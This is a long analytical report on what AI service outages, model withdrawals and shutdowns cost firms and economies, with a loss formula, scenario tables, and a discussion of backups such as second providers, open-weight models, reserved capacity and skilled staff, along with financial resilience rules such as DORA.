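Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, withdrew its service from under-18s more gradually. In October 2025 it announced that they would lose open-ended chats within a month. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and it lowered that limit over the following weeks. This gave teenagers time to say goodbye, but it also left them using a service that the company had already decided was unsuitable for them.

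Most of what researchers know about these losses comes from people who answered a survey around the time of a shutdown or joined a protest online. Users who switched to another app without much distress are largely missing from the studies, so researchers can't tell from them how common severe distress is. The studies may also miss the most isolated users, who had nobody else to tell.

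## Does the comparison with electricity hold, and what losses does it predict?

People respond to AI cuts much as they respond to power cuts, by waiting, finding a substitute or going without, but the average employer loses far less. American survey data suggest that an hour without any AI reduces that hour's output by about 2%, whereas Indian factories lost revenue roughly in proportion to the electricity they didn't get. The gap between AI and power losses is much smaller for a software company, and AI can also fail in ways that electricity can't.

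### Where the comparison works

The comparison with electricity fits best when a firm's software calls a model thousands of times a day, as a support bot does. The model is remote, so the firm can't repair it. The firm also can't stock up on answers to questions its customers haven't asked yet. It shares chips with the provider's other customers, so a surge in their demand can slow its service.

Even here, AI outages differ from power cuts. Software that a model has already written keeps running during an AI outage, as the trading bots on Ethereum did. An overload at one AI provider also doesn't usually spread to another, whereas a power shortage in one city affects the whole grid.

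| | Electricity | AI services | Which cut tends to do more harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users have left | Usually nothing until the power returns | Often an older or smaller model | Power |
| Work that can wait | Some | A lot | Power |
| Doing the work by hand | Impossible for most machines | Possible for most tasks, but slower | Power |
| Switching supplier | A generator runs the same machines | Another model may need new instructions and tests | AI |
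| Noticing poor quality | Lights dim and motors slow down | Users may not notice for weeks | AI |
| Foreign control | Most countries generate most of their own | Few countries have a leading provider | AI |

### Why losing AI usually costs less

Most people who use AI at work use it for only part of what they do. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) draws on a survey of nearly 14,000 American workers. For fewer than 3% of tasks, at least half of the people who do the task use AI for it. That share doesn't exceed 70% for any task, so at least three in ten of the people who do each task in the survey still do it without AI.

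AI also rarely does a whole task. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), software design was the task workers most often handed over completely or almost completely, and only 10% of those who do it had done so. Participants in the four-day study by Oh and colleagues compared working without AI to living without a dishwasher, a car or Google. People can do without most of these for a few days, with some lost time and irritation.

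Waiting is often the sensible response to a cut in AI service. Rowe (2026), a heavy user of Claude, describes setting work aside after reaching a usage limit, because AI could do in five minutes what would take an hour by hand. If the limit lifts in two hours, it makes sense to do something else until then. Outages were harder to deal with because Rowe didn't know whether to wait or start again in another model, even though Gemini was a good substitute.

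Automated work interrupted by an outage doesn't always get done later. Anthropic (2026) reported that during an outage on 13 November 2026, some scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late and others didn't run at all. A late report may still be useful, but a skipped one can't be until someone notices it is missing.

### Where losing AI could be worse

A model can get worse without anyone being sure that it has. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 to three changes. One had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human reviewers and several kinds of automated test, and engineers took over a week to find it. At first, neither the company's tests nor its own use of the tool reproduced the problems users reported.

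Uptime figures don't count faulty answers, which can do more harm than missing ones because someone has to find and undo the damage. Workers told Epoch AI that they used 66% of AI's output unchanged or with only minor edits, so many mistakes probably get through.

Replacing a failed AI service is also harder than replacing grid power. *TokenBank* (2026), a proposal for financial contracts that cover AI services, notes that providers differ in their models, speed, reliability and conditions of use. Even after a firm adapts its software, the new model may do some jobs worse.

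Rival services can fail together, as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did in September 2026. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) lists Gemini as a fourth, although Google reported no incident. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, warns that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud computing and trained models, and calls for closer monitoring of them (FSB, 2025). Trouble can also start in a service that the AI uses. On 12 November 2026 a Microsoft fault disrupted the tools that let Claude read email and calendars for more than 24 hours.

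A legal order can cut off a whole country's access to an AI model at once. In June 2026, a letter from the US government made two models unavailable worldwide within hours. A government can't usually shut down another country's power stations this way.

The people who used to do the work may also have left. One in five workers told Epoch AI that AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor, and a firm can't rehire that contractor for an outage that lasts an afternoon. In Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), American finance executives expected the share of routine clerical jobs to fall by more than two percentage points over three years. The evidence that experienced workers lose skills is thinner, but a firm can lose its ability to work without AI just because staff leave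 and it doesn't replace them.

### How much output depends on AI today?

In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. In the same survey, users estimated how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. Their estimates add up to 2.2% of all hours worked, up from 1.4% at the end of 2024, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

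For every 100 hours worked, then, people spend 6.3 using AI on work that would take 8.5 without it. Doing all the work without AI would take 102.2 hours, so by this measure AI helps with 8.3% of it (8.5 out of 102.2). If AI vanished and people worked the same hours, about a quarter of the AI-assisted work (2.2 out of 8.5) would not get done, which is about 2.1% of total output. An earlier round of the survey implies a similar loss. It found workers 33% more productive in each hour they used AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025), so without AI they would lose a quarter of that hour's output.

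Other estimates are lower. Workers spend some of the time they save on breaks rather than extra output, and people are bad at guessing how long a task would have taken. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) estimates a productivity gain of 1.1% for late 2024, somewhat less than the share of hours saved. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. But the changes in revenue and staffing that they attributed to AI implied a gain of only about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. The researchers suspect that revenue takes time to catch up.

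AI's measured effect is even smaller in national statistics. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had little effect on total productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup in growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful economy-wide link, but found productivity gains of about 30% in two uses.

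A few industries probably depend on AI much more than the average. Output per worker in the American information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing, grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Not all of that growth comes from AI, because the sector has averaged 7.7% a year since 2010. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, which helps explain why a large gain there barely affects the national figure.

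The loss from removing AI could still be larger than the gain from having it, because a firm that has sacked its typists can't go back to typing. The worker survey also leaves out models that run inside software without a worker using them, and those may stop completely in an outage.

### A formula for the yearly loss

A simple formula multiplies five shares:

yearly loss as a share of output = hours down × work done with AI × output of that work that depends on AI × part not deferred × part not saved by a fallback

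The third share already assumes that people carry on by hand, so "fallback" here means another model. The formula also assumes that people work by hand as well as they did before AI. Suppose a team produces 100 reports with AI and used to produce 75 without it, but would now produce only 65 without it. The ten missing reports are an extra loss of 10% of the work done with AI. This loss can be included by adding a second product, which replaces the third share with this 10% and keeps the other shares the same.

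The table applies the formula to three cases, as illustrations rather than forecasts. The figures for work done with AI come from the American survey, while those for skill loss, deferral and fallbacks are guesses, informed where possible by studies of past cuts.

| | Scattered outages all year | Three weeks without the best model | Six months without any hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours down | 1.05% | 5.8% | 50% |
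| Work done with AI | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Output of that work that depends on AI | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Extra loss from working worse than before AI | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Part not deferred | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Part not saved by a fallback | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Yearly loss of output | 0.005% | 0.012% | 1.2% |
| Loss for a firm that produces $10 million a year | $545 | $1,200 | $116,000 |

### Scattered outages

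The first case uses 98.95% uptime, the figure for the Claude API at its worst in spring 2026. By 26 August Anthropic (2026) was reporting 99.46% over the previous 90 days, which would roughly halve the loss. However, outages may cluster in working hours, when demand is highest. If all 92 hours of downtime fell within a 2,000-hour working year, the loss would be more than four times that in the first case, but still only 0.02% of output.

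The loss depends far more on what a firm does. Suppose a software company uses AI for 80% of its work, would lose 60% of that work's output without it, makes up a quarter of the loss later and has no second model to switch to. It would lose 0.38% of its output, or $37,800 on output of $10 million, which is about 70 times the average firm's loss from the same outages.

### Three weeks without the best model

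This case resembles the suspension of Claude Fable 5, and the estimated loss depends almost entirely on how well the older model does the job. The table's estimate is based on the older model saving 90% of the output at risk. If it saved only half, the loss would be five times as large, or $6,000 for the $10 million firm. But Fable 5's users showed no clear slowdown when they went back to an older model, so the true loss may have been closer to zero.

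That could change if the newest model can do something that older ones can't. A firm that had built a product on that ability would lose the product in a cut, and it couldn't estimate the loss from the average worker's experience.

### Six months without any hosted model

The third case has no precedent. It would take something like a war, a global agreement to shut models down, or, for a single country, a ban on foreign services combined with too few chips at home. In the table, 20% of the output at risk survives because some people could run open-weight models on their own machines. Few do so now; in a March 2026 poll cited by Carollo and colleagues, fewer than 6% of American AI users used open models. Many more would try, but they would be competing for the same hardware.

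In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, about the size of America's, a 1.2% loss is roughly $350 billion. While the cut lasted, output would be about 2.3% lower. That would be serious, comparable to a mild recession, but the economy would keep functioning. The 1.2% estimate assumes that people would work worse during the cut than they did before AI. Without that assumption, the yearly loss would be 0.8%.

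The result depends most on the share of work done with AI. If that share rose to 40%, and half of that work's output depended on AI, the same six months would reduce a year's output by 9.6%. That is near the top of the 5–10% range for revenue lost by Indian factories, but the loss would affect offices too. Firms would probably reduce the loss over the six months by hiring people and changing what they sell, which the formula does not include.

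Nobody can say with much confidence when AI will do 40% of the work. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that two influential 2024 papers reached very different conclusions by putting different assumptions into the same formula for AI's effect on productivity. Baslandze and colleagues report that Daron Acemoglu expected a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points every year. We should expect forecasts that use the loss formula to differ just as widely.

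### What the formula misses

The formula makes the loss from a two-hour outage exactly twice the loss from a one-hour outage, which is wrong when work piles up. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) models such backlogs and finds that costs rise faster than the length of the outage.

If a help desk receives 60 questions an hour and can answer 80 with the help of AI, an outage that stops it from answering any for an hour leaves 60 questions waiting. Once service returns, the desk can clear only 20 of these an hour on top of the new ones, so catching up takes three hours, and customers wait a combined 120 hours. An outage twice as long leaves 120 questions waiting and takes six hours to catch up from, and customers wait a combined 480 hours, four times as much.

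Businesses report much larger losses from computer failures than the formula predicts for AI outages. The same paper cites a 2024 survey by the research firm ITIC in which more than 90% of medium-sized and large companies put the cost of an hour's downtime above $300,000. A company that produces $1 billion of output in a 2,000-hour year produces $500,000 an hour. If losing AI cut that output by 2.1%, the company would lose about $10,000 an hour, before allowing for work it could postpone or do another way. The surveys cover failures of any important computer system, including payment systems, so they are a poor guide to AI outages today. They may become a better guide as companies build AI into those systems.

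A long cut would also hurt the companies that build and supply AI. AI-related activity could account for about a third of American economic growth, according to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026). Much of this is spending on data centres and equipment, which would fall sharply if nobody could use hosted models for six months. Builders and chipmakers would lose income even if they didn't use AI themselves, and their losses could exceed those of AI's users.

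### Small averages and serious harm

Suppose 10,000 firms each lose $545 to scattered outages, as in the first case, for a total of $5.45 million. The formula would give the same average if one hospital or payment company lost the full $5.45 million and the other 9,999 firms lost nothing. It also leaves out deaths.

Hospitals use a lot of AI, but an outage would not make most of these uses dangerous. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their patient records, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology. These systems estimate, for instance, which patients are likely to return to hospital or are developing a disease. Many are statistical models that don't depend on a chatbot company, so they might keep working when ChatGPT is down. Generative AI was less common. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports a survey in which 31.5% of hospitals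 had it in their records systems in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

One popular use is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Nearly two-thirds of hospitals that use Epic, a records system, had adopted it, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). If the software fails, doctors can type their own notes, though they will see fewer patients or go home later. Direct care depends on AI much less. Only 10.4% of practical and vocational nurses use AI at work, according to Equitable Growth, and nobody in the survey reported using it to help with medical procedures or take samples from patients.

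The more dangerous failure is a warning system that stops without anyone noticing. Nurses who have learned to rely on an alert when a patient gets worse may take silence to mean that the patient is fine.

In October 2025, the FSB found that banks' use of generative AI in critical functions appeared limited, though they were exploring new uses. A card payment doesn't need a language model to go through. The greater risk to payments is a failure that hits many banks at once because they share a supplier. In August 2026, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, called for preparation for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", including from cyberattacks as well as ordinary failures (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

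The evidence on logistics is thin. No one in the American worker survey reported using AI to drive trucks, but the survey wouldn't detect a model that plans routes or reads customs forms automatically. Driverless vehicles show how a remote failure could block a road. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Outage Shows AI Is Straining the Digital Stack* reports that China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences after an incident involving dozens of Baidu's cars, which typically depend on cloud-linked systems. But these cars don't run on chatbots, so we can infer little from the incident about how a warehouse would cope without Claude.

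Computer security already depends heavily on AI. Equitable Growth found that 85.4% of information security analysts use it, among the highest rates of any occupation. Their work is among the hardest to defer, because attackers won't wait for the service to return. Attackers who have downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it during a cut. An ordinary office could have caught up on two weeks of missed work, but the security teams that lost Mythos 5 in June 2026 couldn't undo any attack that had succeeded in that time.

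## What can firms, households and governments keep in reserve?

The security teams that lost Mythos 5 in June 2026 needed a substitute that was ready before the cut. A firm can prepare one by opening an account with a second provider, paying its existing provider for reserved capacity, running an open-weight model on its own hardware, storing answers and written procedures, or keeping staff who can do the work without AI.

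| Reserve | One provider fails for a few hours | Several providers fail together | Someone withdraws the model | The internet goes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Helps | Helps only if it is still up | Usually helps | No help |
| Reserved capacity | Helps only against overload | Little help | No help | No help |
| Open-weight model on own hardware | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
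| Stored answers and procedures | Help with routine work | Help with routine work | Help until they go out of date | Help if stored locally |
| Staff who can work unaided | Help, but slowly | Help, but slowly | Help, but slowly | Help, but slowly |

### A second provider

Unlike a diesel generator, a second AI provider costs almost nothing until the firm uses it, because AI companies usually charge software customers by the token. According to Willison, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

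Keeping a second model ready mainly takes staff time, since someone has to adapt the firm's software to it and keep testing it. Many providers also give new accounts low usage limits and raise them as the customer spends more, so in an emergency an unused backup account may handle only a small part of the firm's work. Everyone else who planned to switch will also be switching at the same time.

### When two subscriptions are really one

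Two AI products can share a dependency at any point in the supply chain. A coding tool and a chat app from different companies may both send their requests to Claude. Two different models may run in the same cloud region, or even the same building. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people, although neither company's models had failed.

Buying the same model through two clouds protects a firm if one cloud fails, but not if the model is withdrawn, as when Fable 5 disappeared from every cloud at once. A firm can also lose access to both services at once if it sends all its requests through one switching program or makes staff log in to both with the same identity system.

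Even a small overlap in the causes of failure can greatly increase the time that two services are down together. Two services with 98.95% uptime would both be down for only about 58 minutes a year if they failed independently. But if a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a shared cause, both are down for 9.2 hours a year from that cause, and unrelated outages that happen to coincide bring the total to about ten hours. The second provider still prevents most of the downtime, but the firm is without service for about ten times as long as it would expect if it assumed the failures were independent.

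A firm can ask its suppliers which clouds, regions and network companies they use, but the answers go out of date. For example, a customer who paired Claude with Grok in April 2026 was using services from two rival companies. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from Grok's owner, which made the two services less independent.

### Rehearsing the switch

A backup model may accept the same instructions but behave differently, sometimes in obvious ways. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can't read images, so a firm that uses AI to process scanned invoices couldn't switch to it.

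Models also differ in their settings. Willison found from the files that come with Tencent's Hy4 Preview that it accepts only two levels of thinking, "high" and none, so a program that asks for a medium level gets an error. He called Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from Alibaba, excellent, but found that it thinks far too long unless the user changes the default, which could make a help desk painfully slow.

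The simplest check is to save a few hundred past requests with the answers that staff accepted, then run the requests through the backup and compare its answers. If the backup gets 2% of cases badly wrong, a test of 50 cases has a 36% chance of finding no such errors, but with 200 cases the chance is under 2%. The test should include the rare cases where a mistake would be expensive, because a random sample may contain none.

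Backup agents need a harder test because they take actions as well as answer questions. The backup might call the wrong tool, stop too early or act without permission where the first model would have asked. It may also take over a half-finished job. If the first agent paid an invoice but failed before recording the payment, the second could pay it again. The firm's own software should therefore record each completed step outside the model, so that the backup can check the record before acting.

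After that, the firm can block its main provider for an hour on a quiet afternoon and see what breaks. This should reveal problems that checking answers would miss, such as an expired password, a low usage limit, or a scheduled task that nobody knew was using AI. Sending the backup a small share of ordinary work all year keeps the account active and reveals faults sooner. The firm should repeat the test whenever either model changes, which in 2026 meant every few months.

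Open-weight models make some of this easier. Soon after Moonshot released the files for Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven companies were selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter. A customer can move between them and keep the same model, so most of the instructions written for it should still work. However, the hosts may compress the model differently, and they may rent computers from the same cloud provider.

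### How good is a downloaded model?

Open-weight models are very good backups for firms that can run the largest ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Ergo matched Claude Fable 5, the model that Anthropic had to switch off in June. By this measure, anyone with enough hardware can now run an equivalent of Fable 5 that nobody can withdraw.

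How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry found in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, only matched scores that closed models had reached more than half a year earlier. So security teams, who are least able to wait out a cut, also have a weaker fallback than most.

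Being a few months behind the newest models probably matters little for everyday work, since developers who went back from Fable 5 to an older model showed no clear slowdown. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that both open and closed models can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but only closed models can handle tasks of eight to twelve hours. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to gain ground mainly in repetitive automation. Firms can also test a fallback most easily on this kind of work, because they have thousands of past examples.

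The best open-weight models are far too big for an office computer. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes. Willison ran a 16.8-gigabyte compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier small model from Alibaba, on his own machine at about 25 tokens a second. He considers models of this size suitable for a reasonably powerful laptop. In August, the successor to Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen 3.8 27B, came within a point of GLM-5.2, a model nearly 28 times larger, on another index. Small models may do better on such tests than in an office, where people ask about obscure facts and upload long documents, so a firm shouldn't choose one by its test ranking.

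The Decoder notes that a provider can't change or shut down a model that users host themselves. A government could still make using such a model illegal. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Licences can also limit who may sell access. For example, hosting companies with revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3.

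### What would a backup cost?

The break-even formula for a generator also works for AI backups. The imaginary translation agency in the first section, for example, loses $400 for each hour of outage, or $200 if it has an office computer that runs an open-weight model.

If the computer costs $6,000 and lasts three years, it costs $2,000 a year. The $6,000 is only an assumption, because hardware prices vary a lot with the price of memory. Two hours of testing and updates a month, at $50 an hour, add $1,200 a year. The hosted second provider needs the same testing and costs about $4 per hour of use, if the agency sends Kimi K3.1 Pro a million tokens an hour and receives 200,000.

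The last two rows of the table use rented H200 chips at $6.53 an hour, the price in late November 2026. The agency keeps them running all year so they are certain to be available. Two chips have enough memory for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a medium-sized model whose files take up 167 gigabytes. Kimi K3 would need about 16 chips.

| Backup | Fixed cost a year | Share of work finished on time (assumed) | Saving per hour of outage | Break-even hours a year |
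|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second hosted provider | $1,200 | 90% | $356 | 3.4 |
| Office computer, small model | $3,200 | 50% | $200 | 16 |
| Two rented H200s, medium model | $115,600 | 75% | $300 | 385 |
| Sixteen rented H200s, large model | $916,400 | 90% | $360 | 2,546 |

At the Claude API's lowest uptime in spring 2026, the agency would have about 21 hours of outages in a 2,000-hour working year, so the computer would just pay for itself. At the 99.46% uptime that Anthropic reported in August, the agency would have about 11 hours of outages, and the computer would cost more than it saved. The second provider is worthwhile at either level. The last option would never pay for itself, because it would need more hours of outages to break even than there are in the working year.

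An agency that already has a second provider needs the computer only when both are unavailable. If both were out for three working weeks, or 120 hours, the computer would save $24,000, so it would be worth buying if the agency put the chance of such a cut above 13% a year. That seems high for a translation agency in Ohio, but perhaps not for one in a country whose government shuts down the internet during elections.

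Local models make even less sense as a way to save money on ordinary work. At 25 tokens a second, a machine running for the whole working year would produce 180 million tokens. The same output would cost $1,800 from Kimi K3.1 Pro, or about $49 from DeepSeek's V4 Flash at $0.27 per million output tokens. The local machine could produce more by handling several requests at once, but hosting companies do that too, with better chips. Privacy is a stronger reason to run a model locally, and a law firm that already does so to protect privacy has a backup at almost no extra cost.

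Renting two H200s only during outages would cost $274 for 21 hours, but this backup would have been unavailable when customers most needed it. Nobody could rent an H100 on demand from February to April 2026, when Claude kept failing.

### Reserved capacity, stored answers and ordinary software

Cloud companies sell reserved capacity, which guarantees a customer a set processing rate and costs the same whether the customer uses it or not. It protects against throttling and surges in other customers' demand. A firm that uses 60% of its reservation on average pays 1.67 times as much for each token as one that uses all of it. A reservation does not protect against a software fault or a government order. The usual compensation for an outage is a credit on the bill, and the translation agency might get back $4 for an hour that cost it $400.

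Stored answers are much cheaper. The help desk in the previous section receives 60 questions an hour, and an hour's outage leaves its customers waiting a combined 120 hours. If the desk could answer half the questions from storage during the outage, the backlog would be 30 and the combined wait would fall to 37.5 hours. The wait falls by more than half because a shorter queue also clears sooner. Stored answers can give last year's price or describe a product the firm no longer sells, so someone has to keep them up to date.

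A firm can also replace some AI calls with ordinary software. For example, it can ask a model once to write a program that sorts invoices, instead of asking the model to sort every invoice. That program keeps working during an outage, as the Ethereum trading bots did. It will fail when a supplier changes its invoice layout, but the AI service will probably be back by then.

With written procedures, people know which jobs come first and who may decide to switch to a backup. The procedures should also list every scheduled task, since some of Claude's scheduled tasks never ran in November 2026. People should be able to find a copy without the AI assistant.

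### People who can do the work unaided

Skilled staff are the only reserve that also protects against a model that is subtly wrong, because they can spot the errors. But they need practice, which is expensive.

On a day without AI, the software company in the previous section would lose 48% of its normal output. Two practice days in a 250-day working year would therefore cost 0.38% of annual output, as much as the company was expected to lose from a year of scattered outages, so short outages alone can't justify them. The main reasons for practice are to prepare for longer cuts and to catch mistakes, and they are strongest for the few tasks where an error or a delay would do serious harm. Airlines face a similar choice, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often.

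Hiring fewer juniors could weaken this reserve without anyone noticing for years. Suppose a firm has 30 experienced people, loses three a year, and hires three juniors a year who each need five years to become fully competent. If it stops hiring, the number of experienced people stays at 30 for five years, because the juniors it already has replace those who leave. The number then falls by three a year, reaching 15 ten years after hiring stopped. If the firm starts hiring again then, the first new juniors will need another five years to become fully competent.

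Firms may already be training fewer juniors. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, reported in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the American jobs most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall AI caused. A single firm can hire experienced people from its rivals, but not if those rivals have also stopped training juniors. Hiring juniors isn't enough if they let AI do the thinking, because the evidence on learning suggests that some will never acquire the skill.

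### What European companies keep

A week after the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, executives at the VivaTech conference in Paris told Reuters what their companies kept in reserve. Marchandon reports in *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* that Siemens, Renault, Orange and the data company ChapsVision all used a mix of American, Chinese and European models.

| Company | Models and suppliers it named |
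|---|---|
| Siemens | DeepSeek, Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron, plus other American and European models |
| Renault | Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Dataiku and DeepSeek, though it made little use of DeepSeek |
| ChapsVision | Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen |
| Orange | Said its own infrastructure could run any open-source model, including Chinese ones |

The companies were already doing this before the order, so the interviews don't show that the order changed what they bought. Marchandon writes that such limits were pushing major companies to spread the risk faster. This is plausible, but the article gives no before-and-after figures.

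A company that uses several models has a backup only if one model can take over another's work. If it uses Claude to write code and Qwen to sort documents, for example, losing Claude stops the coding unless Qwen can do it. ChapsVision came closest to describing such a backup when it defined sovereignty as having a credible alternative ready in case a key service is cut. None of the four said how long a switch would take or whether they had tried one.

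Cedrik Neike, who runs Siemens' digital industries business, told Reuters that people often confuse sovereignty with self-sufficiency, which he called "absolutely not the way to do it". Orange compared running a Chinese model on European computers to buying a painting in China and bringing it home, since the model sends no data back. The comparison accurately describes where the data goes, but the model can still write faulty code. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre are testing these models alongside American and European ones.

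European companies relied on Chinese models partly because they saw few others to download. Octave Klaba, head of the French cloud company OVHcloud, said in June that European open models were "not impressive" and that only Chinese ones remained. That changed when Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. Reiners points out that cheap Chinese models have become attractive just as European governments are growing warier of Chinese technology. An American open-weight model could avoid that problem. The US government can't switch off a copy that a European firm has already downloaded, though it could block the export of the next version.

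### Rules that make banks prepare

Finance has the strictest rules on backup. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, report serious incidents, and consider before signing a contract whether they are becoming too dependent on one supplier. They must also prepare and test an exit plan for any service that supports a critical function.

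DORA defines technology services broadly enough to include a hosted AI model, so a bank would have to plan for losing a model it uses to approve loans. It would have much less to do for one it uses to polish emails. The register also covers important subcontractors, so it could show that a bank's two AI suppliers rent from the same cloud provider.

These duties fall on the bank. DORA lets European regulators supervise a technology company directly only if they name it as critical to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Regulators can inspect the listed companies, make recommendations and fine those that refuse to cooperate, but they can't order a company to keep a model running. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using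 a supplier, but that would also cut off the service suddenly.

The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", with rules in force since January 2025. A company that the Treasury designates must map what its services depend on, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and report major incidents to regulators and customers. In January 2026 a committee of MPs complained that the Treasury had not designated any company in the first year. The committee wanted the regime to cover the AI and cloud companies that finance depends on, and asked regulators to run stress tests involving AI. An AI provider has no duties under the regime until the Treasury designates it, although banks must still follow their own resilience rules.

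The Financial Stability Board, which can't make binding rules, has called for closer monitoring of AI suppliers. This matters mainly because a single bank can't see how many of its competitors have chosen the same backup. If every bank in a country pairs Claude with ChatGPT, the whole banking system depends on the same two providers, even though each bank has a backup.

Other sectors have weaker protection. The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations to plan how to keep operating during disruptions and to manage risks from suppliers. But unlike DORA, it does not provide for direct supervision of critical technology companies.

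### Computing power at home

A government can also try to ensure that some AI runs within its borders. Davies (2026) reports that French and German ministers called for European technological sovereignty at VivaTech, and the European Commission has proposed laws to support domestic cloud, AI and chip industries. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes plans for five AI "gigafactories", very large public-private data centres that will take years to build. The Commission has said that each should have around 100,000 advanced chips, twice as many as the H200s in the lease that Anthropic decided not to renew in 2026.

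If each chip could process roughly 1,000 tokens a second, the five sites together could handle 30 billion tokens a minute, about twice the traffic on OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. That would be a substantial reserve, though none of the five would help with a cut next year. Researchers and companies will also want to use the chips every day, and busy chips can help in an emergency only if their owners have agreed in advance to interrupt other work.

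Domestic data centres don't remove every foreign dependence. Euronews' *France carves its own path in AI race with Nvidia’s help* (2026) describes a national effort that relies on an American chipmaker. This dependence matters less in a sudden cut, because chips already bought would keep working if Washington banned new sales. Europe would then have a fixed supply of computing power that slowly became outdated.

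The data centres also need a model to run, and a public body can produce one. According to Mozilla, a Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, training data and code. A reserve model doesn't have to match the best American one, but it has to be good enough for the jobs people would need it for in an emergency. A government could get a better reserve within weeks by downloading the best open-weight models now, testing them on public services, and paying domestic data centres to be ready to run them.

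European supply also costs more. Karine Brunet, chief operating officer of the consultancy Capgemini, said that European cloud alternatives carry premiums of up to 40%, Euronext reports. A firm that spends $100,000 a year on cloud services could pay up to $40,000 more a year if it moved everything, or up to $4,000 more if it moved only the most important tenth. European companies are still trying to build local supply. On 3 December eight groups announced in Paris that they would collaborate on AI, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026).

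### Who has no reserve?

USC's *Too Big To Fail* (2025), an unsigned article about the failure of Amazon's cloud in October 2025, argues that only wealthy companies can afford full protection. This is true of duplicate cloud systems, which are expensive to build and keep synchronized, but less true of AI. A household can open free accounts with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in ten minutes, whereas a Lebanese family that couldn't afford a generator subscription had no electricity during power cuts. Free accounts have low limits, and providers may cut them first in a shortage, but they are enough for most household uses.

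A small firm's main problem is that it often doesn't choose its AI provider. A dentist who buys booking software with an AI receptionist may not know which model the receptionist uses, and she can't switch to another. Her only backup is whatever the software company has arranged. She can ask the company which provider it uses, whether it has a second one and when it last tried switching. If she gets no clear answer, she needs a person who can take bookings and a copy of the appointments that doesn't depend on the software.

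Places with poor internet access need models that work offline. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. A tool like that does one job well, but it can't replace a general assistant. Cheap laptops don't have enough memory to run a good general model, so the people most likely to lose their connection are often the least able to keep a model at home.

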